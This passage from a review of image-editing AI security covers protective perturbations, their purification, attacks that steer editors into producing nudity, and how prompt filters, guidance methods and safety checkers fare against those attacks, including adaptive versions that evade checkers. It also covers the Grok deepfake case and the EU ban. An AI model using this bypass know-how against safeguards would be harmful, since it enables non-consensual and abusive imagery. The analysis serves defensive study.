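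Zhao and colleagues also gave protected pictures to Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT and Gemini, and report that all of them edited these as well as clean pictures. They show only a few examples, but *MIRAGE* had a similar result in a larger test on three commercial services, so the examples are probably typical. Someone who uses such a service can often edit a protected picture without purifying it first. Purification matters more to someone who wants to keep using an open inpainting model, perhaps because they need a true mask to leave a face untouched.

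An owner could instead compute the perturbation for a newer editor. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist for Step1X-Edit, a transformer used without masks, the perturbations disrupted its edits. Purification raised the PSNR from 17.7–20.1 to 22.6–23.0. The purifier was also a transformer, so a purifier doesn't need to be a different type of network from the editor. The test didn't include purified clean pictures, so it is unclear how much of the protection survived.

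VETO's joint perturbation for two editors shows that an owner can protect an image against more than one model before releasing it. But the owner can only target editors that already exist and have public weights.

### Compression and cropping

Photographs are often compressed or cropped with no intent to remove a protection. Choi and colleagues tested DiffusionGuard under both conditions and concluded that it stays effective, though their results for unseen masks are weaker.

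In one test, protected photographs were compressed at four strengths and the edits were scored by CLIP directional similarity, where a lower score means that the edit followed the prompt less well. Without compression, DiffusionGuard scored 1.46 points lower than PhotoGuard. This lead shrank to 0.58 points at the lightest compression and 0.11 at the heaviest. At the heaviest compression, all five protections tested were within 0.14 points of one another, and Mist was marginally ahead of DiffusionGuard.

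Choi and colleagues did not compress or crop unprotected photographs for comparison, so their scores do not separate the effect of the protection from the effect of compression or cropping. On unseen masks, AdvDM had almost no effect on uncropped photographs, scoring 24.27 against 24.29 for no protection, but its score fell to 22.68 after cropping and enlargement. Cutting away part of a perturbation is unlikely to strengthen it, so the cropping itself probably made every edit worse. DiffusionGuard's score of 22.01 in the same test therefore overstates how much protection remained.

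Zhao and colleagues ran the missing control for compression by also compressing clean photographs. On version 1.5, edits of these had a PSNR of 22.23, compared with 18.35 for compressed photographs protected by DiffusionGuard and 16.27 for those protected by AdvDM, so a good part of the perturbation's effect survived. But compression raised DiffusionGuard's ImageReward score from −0.455 to 0.026, against 0.104 for compressed clean photographs, so the edits were still different but no longer much worse.

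Tang and Bharati (2026) conclude in *PREEMPT* that routine processing alone usually isn't enough to defeat protection. They compressed, blurred, cropped, flipped and brightened pictures protected at a budget of 12/255 by PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and a score-distillation method, then compared the processed pictures with the originals. The average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89 for protected pictures and 0.97 for unprotected ones.

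This test shows that the perturbation still changes a recognition model's representation of the picture, but it doesn't involve a diffusion editor. That representation can change slightly while the picture remains easy to edit, so the result doesn't conflict with the losses of protection that the other teams measured after compression.

### Several edits in a row

People often edit a picture more than once. Tang and Bharati's main contribution is to test chains of up to four edits. Some chains repeat one kind of edit, such as a change of style, and others mix edits with compression or cropping. Their main results use InstructPix2Pix, which takes no mask, on images of faces, artworks and objects.

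After one edit, unprotected pictures had an average similarity of 0.73 to the original. Pictures protected with AdvDM averaged 0.27, and those protected with the other three methods averaged between 0.45 and 0.47. A lower score means less of the subject survived the edit, which is what the owner wants.

Similarity also falls when someone edits an unprotected picture several times, because each edit changes something. It reached about 0.49 after four edits of one kind and 0.64 after four mixed steps. To allow for this, Tang and Bharati put clean pictures through the same chains and subtracted:

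$$\Delta(d) = S_{\text{clean}}(d) - S_{\text{prot}}(d)$$

Here $S$ is the similarity to the original and $d$ is the number of edits so far. The difference stayed positive, so pictures that began with protection lost more of their subject than clean ones did.

The paper's main measure is less useful for perturbations. It divides the similarity after $d$ edits by the similarity before any edit and treats a fall as lost protection. That makes sense for the watermarks the study also covers, which are meant to remain readable. But when a perturbation is meant to spoil edits, a fall in similarity is a sign that it worked. After one edit, the ratio is about 0.31 for AdvDM and about 0.52 for Mist, which ranks Mist as the better protection even though AdvDM disrupted the edit far more. The paper's finding that protection wears off steadily along a chain of edits depends on this measure and is therefore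 doubtful.

Even the positive difference doesn't show that the perturbation is still active after four edits, because any damage to the first edit carries over to the later ones. In the chains with one kind of edit, 63 to 93 per cent of the total fall in similarity came at the first step. A real user would probably discard a bad first result and try again, which the chains don't allow for.

Whether the perturbation survives an edit should depend heavily on whether the editor uses a mask. A mask-free editor regenerates every pixel, so little of the original perturbation is likely to remain after one good edit. Inpainting software that pastes back the kept pixels leaves the perturbation on them, where it can still affect the next edit. The chains of edits in the main experiments don't test this difference.

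Tang and Bharati study what happens to a picture in ordinary use, so they treat deliberate purification, which assumes an informed adversary, as a separate question. Their relatively hopeful conclusion and the bleak one of Zhao and colleagues therefore concern different people. Someone who edits a protected photograph with an older open editor, unaware of the perturbation, may well get a poor result, but someone who knows about it or happens to use a different editor may not.

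### Perturbations that make edits follow the prompt

A perturbation can also improve the edits it was meant to disrupt. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that edits of protected images often matched the prompt better than edits of the originals.

The edits used Stable Diffusion 1.5 without a mask. For photographs of everyday scenes, one set of prompts changed a few details, such as turning a girl at a wooden cabin into a boy at a brick house. Another set described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch. Other edits changed the artistic style. Two automatic measures, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, scored how well each result matched its prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edit of the protected picture scored at least as high as the edit of the clean one.

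| Task | Protection | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a scene | PhotoGuard | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Unrelated new scene | PhotoGuard | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| New style for a photograph | PhotoGuard | 77.5 | 68.4 |
| New style for an artwork | Mist | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| New style for an artwork | Glaze | 54.1 | 56.9 |

A perturbation with no effect would give about 50 per cent, or slightly more because ties count. The artwork results are close to that, so they mainly show that protection did not reduce prompt-following. The effect is much clearer for photographs.

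Tang and colleagues attribute the increase in prompt-following to noise. A diffusion model replaces noisy areas with new content guided by the prompt, and the perturbation leaves the latent noisier at each step, which gives the prompt more influence over the edit. They support this explanation by showing that average prompt-following also rose in every setting they tried when they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with faint random noise.

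But better prompt-following may also mean that the editor has lost the photograph's content. If the perturbation hides the girl and the cabin, the editor can draw two cats without preserving either. Tang and colleagues state that the edits still share content with the originals, but their scores compare the edits only with the prompt. The later experiments by Tang and Bharati suggest that much of the original does disappear, at least with InstructPix2Pix. The defence succeeds for someone afraid of appearing in a fake arrest photo if even a well-drawn edit shows a stranger, but it fails for an artist whose composition survives in a new style.

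The effect also appears on Step1X-Edit, a newer mask-free editor. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, edits of clean pictures scored 20.35 on CLIP similarity to the prompt, while edits of protected pictures scored 20.58–21.28. After purification the scores fell back to 20.31–20.49, which suggests that the perturbation caused the rise.

There is little evidence that protection makes masked edits follow the prompt more closely. Choi and colleagues found that three protections covering the whole picture raised CLIP similarity on unseen masks by 0.06 to 0.25 points, from 30.72, while the two confined to the sensitive region lowered it. In Zhao and colleagues' inpainting tests, all six protections lowered ImageReward. An inpainter already generates the editable region from pure noise, so perturbing the kept region can't make the prompt's influence there much stronger.

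### Raising the cost of misuse

Developers can argue that protection is worthwhile even if a determined user will defeat it. Choi and colleagues claim that protection makes malicious editing considerably harder and more expensive. They acknowledge that advanced adversaries may get around it, and also call for ethical guidelines and laws.

Suppose that a forged picture is worth $b$ to the person who wants it, that making it normally costs $c$ in time and money, and that protection adds $k$. Protection then stops only the people for whom

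$$c < b < c + k$$

Its value depends on how many people fall in that range, and $k$ differs greatly between them. Someone with a working purifier spends about a minute per photograph, however many edits they make. Someone who uses a commercial service on a photograph protected for Stable Diffusion may spend no extra time, and may never learn that it was protected. Zhao and colleagues point out that users can bypass a protection unintentionally this way.

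That weakens the argument that protection works against casual misuse, because a casual misuser seems more likely to open a well-known app than to install an old inpainter. Protection is more plausible where it makes the service refuse the request, as *MIRAGE* attempts, or where the user has one open editor and doesn't know how to replace it.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere found that neither Glaze nor a related tool, NightShade, can reliably stop models from learning from artists' work. According to the university, artists and others have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. The downloads indicate demand for protection, but they don't measure how much misuse the tools prevented.

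A controlled experiment could measure $k$ directly. Researchers could ask people with ordinary skills to make harmless edits to protected and unprotected photographs, using any tools they like, and record how many gave up, how long the others took and how many switched editors. The claim about casual misuse would have real support if protection made many people give up, but very little if most of them succeeded with a second app.

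Such an experiment wouldn't show how motivated real abusers are. For that, researchers would need records of actual cases, including which editor produced the picture and whether the abuser had tried others first. They could also run a field trial, publishing similar pictures of consenting or invented people with and without protection and counting the manipulated copies that appear. The trial would need a great many pictures because most are never misused.

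Hönig and colleagues warn that protection tools give a false sense of security. A tool that stops some casual misuse could still leave people worse off if it leads them to publish photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

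## Safeguards in the editor and the service around it

A company that runs an editor can change its safeguards whenever a new attack appears, while the owner of a photograph has only one chance to protect it. The company can screen the prompt, process the uploaded photograph, steer the denoiser away from unsafe concepts, train the model differently or check the finished picture. When Zeng and colleagues tried several of these safeguards against their steering attack, AdvI2I, only the check on the finished picture stopped most attempts. A version of the attack designed to evade this check regained most of its success. Both results were similar with and without a mask.

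### Screening the prompt

Zeng and colleagues tested four text filters on five kinds of disguised prompt. A keyword filter checks for forbidden words. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is, which exposes the odd strings of fragments that automated attacks tend to produce. An embedding filter compares the prompt's vector with those of unsafe concepts. The fourth filter uses a large language model to judge the prompt.

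The filters that need less computation each have an obvious gap. MMA-Diffusion's prompts always succeeded without a filter and never with the keyword filter. With the sensitive words removed, they succeeded in 64 per cent of cases whether or not the keyword filter was on, but in only 2 per cent with the language model. The success rate of SneakyPrompt, an attack whose prompts can be fluent English, fell from 48 per cent without a filter to 46 with the keyword filter, 28 with the perplexity filter and 14 with the language model. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts each filter blocked, so it is hard to tell which filters would be practical for a service.

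None of these filters receives the photograph, so even a perfect one would miss AdvI2I, PReMA (the attack by Wang and colleagues) and instructions drawn on the photograph.

### Judging the picture and the prompt together

Some newer editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit, contain a vision-language model that could judge the whole request. Hou and colleagues asked this model, before the edit began, whether the edited picture would be safe, appropriate and legal. They call this an introspection-based defence. The check adds little time because the model has already processed the photograph and the instruction and can reuse the stored results.

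They tested the safeguard on their benchmark of drawn instructions, using a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit that blocks no requests on its own. The safeguard reduced the share of requests that got through from 100 to 66.9 per cent, and the share that produced a valid and seriously harmful edit from 90.3 to 61.7 per cent.

Hou and colleagues describe the result as comparable to commercial systems. That is fair on average, because GPT Image 1.5 let through 70.3 per cent of requests. But in the child-abuse category, where blocking matters most, the defence still let through 88.7 per cent, more than twice the rate for GPT Image 1.5 or Nano Banana Pro. It did much better on copyright marks, letting through 28.3 per cent. A service that adopted this defence would therefore need something stronger for the worst requests.

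The defence works only if the vision-language model can infer what the user wants. It can interpret an arrow and a caption, but a steering attack uses an ordinary-looking photograph and a harmless prompt, so the model would probably approve the edit. InstructPix2Pix and the Stable Diffusion inpainters have no vision-language model, so a provider would have to add one.

### Processing the photograph

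A provider can try to weaken a perturbation before the image reaches the editor. The simplest way is to add random noise, and Zeng and colleagues did this under the same limit on pixel changes as the attack. The table shows the percentage of cases in which AdvI2I produced nudity with one safeguard on at a time. The adaptive version accounts for both the noise and the check on the finished picture.

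| Safeguard | InstructPix2Pix, basic | Inpainting, basic | InstructPix2Pix, adaptive | Inpainting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Negative prompt | 79.5 | 80.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 78.0 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Random noise on the input | 64.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Diffusion purification | – | 72.5 | – | – |
| Safety checker | 18.0 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 |

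Noise weakened the basic attack by 17 points on InstructPix2Pix and by 12.5 on the inpainter. With 200 test pairs per figure, that difference between the editors could easily be due to chance. Noise weakened the adaptive attack by only 5 or 6 points. A service would also have to add the noise to every upload, so honest users would get slightly worse edits for a modest gain in safety.

Diffusion purification is more elaborate. Zeng and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to the photograph and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. It lowered AdvI2I's success on the inpainter by 10 points. That drop is surprisingly small, given that purification removed almost all the effect of some protective perturbations in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

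AdvI2I may survive purification because it alters photographs far more than a protective perturbation does. A purifier that kept the scene would tend to keep broad shifts in colour and brightness too, and for the same reason it would probably leave a drawn instruction readable. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zeng and colleagues give, which is that a trained generator produces the altered photograph, rather than a procedure that adds noise to it. Their own figures don't support that explanation very well. The encoder-only attack also used a generator, and purification cut its success from 41.5 to 33.5 per cent, a larger proportional drop than AdvI2I's.

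Purification weakens both attackers' perturbations and those that owners add to protect their images. A service that purified every upload would stop a few more steering attacks, but it would also carry out edits that an owner's perturbation might have spoiled.

A provider that wanted to respect owners' wishes could make its editor recognise their photographs. GuardDoor, a 2025 proposal, has the provider retrain its image encoder so that a faint mark, added to a photograph at the owner's request, makes the editor return a meaningless picture. Because the provider builds in this response deliberately, the owner doesn't have to rely on a weakness that the developer may later fix. But the mark does not trigger this response in other companies' editors, and anyone running an open model can use the original encoder. With an inpainter, the mark would also have to work from the kept region alone,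 which is also a difficulty for protective perturbations.

### Steering the denoiser away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion changes the denoising itself. At each step, the denoiser makes an additional prediction for a text $u$ that names the unsafe concept, and the sampler moves away from it. Leaving out the noisy latent and the timestep, the combined prediction is roughly

$$\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(p) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) - \mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(u) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\right)\right]$$

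Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance strength. The weight $\mu$ varies across the latent, so the correction acts mainly where the image is moving towards the concept. Negative prompting applies the same idea more simply, by replacing the empty prompt with $u$.

Safe Latent Diffusion lowered AdvI2I's success by only 3.5 points on InstructPix2Pix and 4 on the inpainter, and the negative prompt lowered it by even less. The formula may explain why, since its inner bracket measures how much the word "nudity" changes the prediction, and in an editor both of the bracket's terms also depend on the photograph. If the altered photograph already leads the denoiser towards nudity, adding the word may change little, which leaves little to subtract. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but measuring the bracket for clean and altered photographs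 would be an easy way to do so.

Safe Latent Diffusion may also have been weak in this test generally. Zeng and colleagues retuned it after finding that even its medium setting badly degraded harmless edits, but they don't report how well the retuned version stops a plainly worded unsafe prompt. It lowered the success of the adapted MMA-Diffusion, which uses unsafe text, by only 5 to 6.5 points. The result is therefore better evidence that the method is hard to use in an editor than that it fails against images in particular.

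### Removing what the model can draw

Zeng and colleagues attribute AdvI2I's low success on Stable Diffusion 3 to the removal of explicit images from its training data. If they are right, removing those images reduced the attack's success more than any of the safeguards tested. The adaptive attack succeeded in 78.5 per cent of cases on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter, and no safeguard in the table lowered that by more than 6.5 percentage points. On Stable Diffusion 3, it succeeded in 33 per cent of cases with no safeguard. Noise, the most effective safeguard there, lowered that only to 27 per cent.

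However, the perturbations were made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so poor transfer could also explain the drop. The attack's high success on FLUX makes that less likely, so the difference seems to come from the training data. But Zeng and colleagues don't establish what explicit material FLUX was trained on. If its data contained as little as Stable Diffusion 3's, filtering could not explain the gap between the two models. The inpainter they tested was also FLUX.1-dev with an added inpainting module, and the module's own training images may have affected what it could generate.

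A cleaner test would be to train the same editor twice, once with explicit images and once without, and attack both copies directly. Until someone does this, data filtering is a plausible but unproven safeguard, with one encouraging result and at least one discouraging result from Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Another option is to remove a concept from a trained model by adjusting its weights. Wang and colleagues warn that such changes take a lot of computation and may damage the model's other abilities. They also claim that safety training inside the model has little effect on PReMA because the attack never uses an unsafe prompt, but they didn't test a model with a concept removed this way. Neither did Zeng and colleagues, whose two concept-removal methods both work through guidance.

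Wang and colleagues' doubts have some basis. Many removal methods change how a model responds to a word without removing its ability to draw what the word names. Zeng and colleagues note that Ring-A-Bell, an attack on text-to-image models, already gets past several of these methods using text alone. An altered photograph would then be another way to reach an ability the model still has.

Removal also works for only some kinds of harm. A developer can leave out explicit pictures and still have a useful editor, but a faked image of an arrest needs only police officers, handcuffs and a street, which the editor has to be able to draw for other purposes.

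### Checking the finished picture

A safety checker examines the output, so it doesn't matter to the checker whether the unsafe content came from a typed prompt, a drawing or a perturbation. The usual design turns the picture into a vector $v$ with an image encoder and compares it with a stored vector $C_i$ for each unsafe concept. It blocks the picture if, for any concept,

$$\cos(v, C_i) > t_i$$

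where $t_i$ is the threshold for that concept.

This was by far the most effective safeguard against the basic attack. It cut AdvI2I's success rate for nudity from 81.5 to 18.0 per cent on InstructPix2Pix and from 82.5 to 10.5 per cent on the inpainter. It was less effective for violence, where about 32 per cent of attempts still succeeded on each editor.

The adaptive version raised the success rate for nudity to 70.5 per cent on InstructPix2Pix and 72.0 per cent on the inpainter. Without any safeguard, it succeeded only about 4 percentage points less often than the basic version. Using a checker the attacker didn't expect helped little. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the checker with one built on a smaller encoder, the attack on the inpainter still succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time. The two checkers were broadly similar, though, and a service that used a vision-language model to describe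 the output might do better.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with the checker built into Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six people judged whether the pictures that got past the checker were unsafe. For sexual content, 12 per cent of PReMA's outputs were unsafe and got past the checker. This rose to 74 per cent when the attack was designed to account for the checker. For disturbing content, the rate rose from 42 to 88 per cent.

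This result is more convincing than most because human judges confirmed that the unsafe content was still there. An attack that anticipates a detector could get past it by producing pictures that are no longer unsafe, and another automatic detector might share the first one's mistakes. But as in the earlier PReMA experiments, nobody limited or measured how much the attack altered the photographs.

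The attacker in these experiments has more to work with than a user of a closed service would. The adaptive attacks need a similar editor and checker, and a service can limit repeated attempts or suspend an account whose outputs keep triggering the check. Zeng and colleagues also tested each safeguard separately, whereas a real service would combine several. The success rate against the combination could be much lower than 70 per cent, or hardly lower if the same altered photographs get past every safeguard.

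### Does a mask help the service?

A provider can see from a mask where the change will be before the editor generates anything. Zeng and colleagues' masks for nudity covered the clothing. A service could use a segmentation model to find the clothes, body and face in the photograph, and check more carefully any request whose mask covers a real person's clothes. With a mask-free editor, a harmless prompt provides no such warning. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a safeguard like this, so what follows is inference.

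The mask would be poor evidence for refusing a request. Someone trying on a jacket in a shopping app masks the same region as someone who wants to undress the person in the photo. A forger who keeps only a face sends the same mask as someone replacing a dull background. Users can also enlarge the mask until it no longer singles out any part of the body.

The mask may be more useful for checking the output. A checker that examines the whole picture could overlook unsafe content in a small patch, and Wang and colleagues claim that such content is harder to catch when PReMA confines it to one region. The service could use the mask to crop the output to the regenerated region and check that part at full size. It is unclear how much this would help. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the checker let through fewer nude pictures from the inpainter than from InstructPix2Pix, though the masks in those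 tests covered a fairly large area.

A mask-free service can recover some of the same information after the edit by comparing the original and edited pictures. This comparison would also show that the clothes had been removed, which the mask alone does not. The mask's only advantage is therefore probably that it is available before the edit, so the service can avoid generating a picture that it will block.

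### Grok

The largest known misuse of an image editor required none of these attacks, and users did not have to draw masks or compute perturbations. In late December 2025, X released a feature for editing posted images with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a surge of sexual deepfakes followed, according to EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users altering photographs of real people, including children, with a few words of plain text.

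Civil-society groups estimated that Grok produced three million non-consensual sexualised images in 11 days, about 20,000 of them showing child sexual abuse, according to tportal's *EU priprema zabranu AI aplikacija za 'digitalno razodijevanje' nakon skandala s Grokom*. Vergnolle puts the number of child-abuse images at 23,000 or more.

A prompt filter and an output check are the obvious safeguards against plainly worded requests, and the scale of the misuse suggests that Grok's were absent or very weak. Vergnolle blames the organisation as well as the technology. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the dangers of their services, but X's annual risk reports under the act didn't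 mention Grok.

X introduced restrictions on 9 January 2026 and more on 14 January, tportal reports, and declared zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Accounts differ on how much this changed. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, xAI declined to block such outputs but limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still make explicit pictures of real people, and threatened to suspend users who made illegal ones. The article also mentions a block on harmful outputs in reply to prompts on X. Both accounts could be partly true, because Grok has three variants, according to Vergnolle, and a restriction on one need not apply to the others.

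A paywall doesn't change what the editor will draw, so it isn't the kind of safeguard the earlier tests examined. It reduces the number of people who can misuse the editor and makes them easier to identify, which may deter some. The European Commission began examining whether X's measures were sufficient, and Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats that investigation as still open.

### The European ban

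The Grok case also led to a change in the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission confirmed on 2 December 2026 that the ban had taken effect that day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

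Whether the ban covers a general-purpose editor depends on its safeguards. A company may not offer a system made to produce such material. It also may not offer a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent this. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and detection of abuse as examples. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

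Both the masked and the mask-free editors in this research could fall under this test, but it is hard to say which safeguards would pass it. A prompt filter alone looks inadequate now that several teams have shown how requests can reach an editor through the image. The output check did best in the experiments, so a large service without one would struggle to claim that it matches the state of the art. Adaptive attacks are harder to judge. Providers have to allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, which surely include drawing an arrow on a photograph but may not include training a separate network against a copy of the model.

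Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* raised this problem in March 2026, when the ban was still a proposal. It argued that lawmakers should make providers explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, so that outside experts could test the claims. Such tests would need evidence such as the success rates Zeng and colleagues report, preferably from current editors with all their safeguards running. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

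The ban also covers less than the experiments count as "unsafe content". For adults, it covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and sexually explicit activity, but not realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are hidden. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear. One was a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The ban does not seem to cover that image, and it does not cover faked arrests or violence. AdvI2I's success rate for nudity counts bare male chests, so it does not measure how often the attack produces illegal pictures.

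The regulation also exempts edits that leave the exposure of a person's body unchanged, such as giving an existing intimate picture a new background. An inpainting service could easily show that an edit met this condition if the body lay in the kept region and the software pasted the original pixels back. A mask-free service would have to compare the original and edited pictures, because its editor may have redrawn the whole picture, including the body.

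Enforcement started slowly. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that a German think tank found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. Better safety checkers won't affect those websites because their operators want the editor to produce nudity. The Commission has instead asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks.
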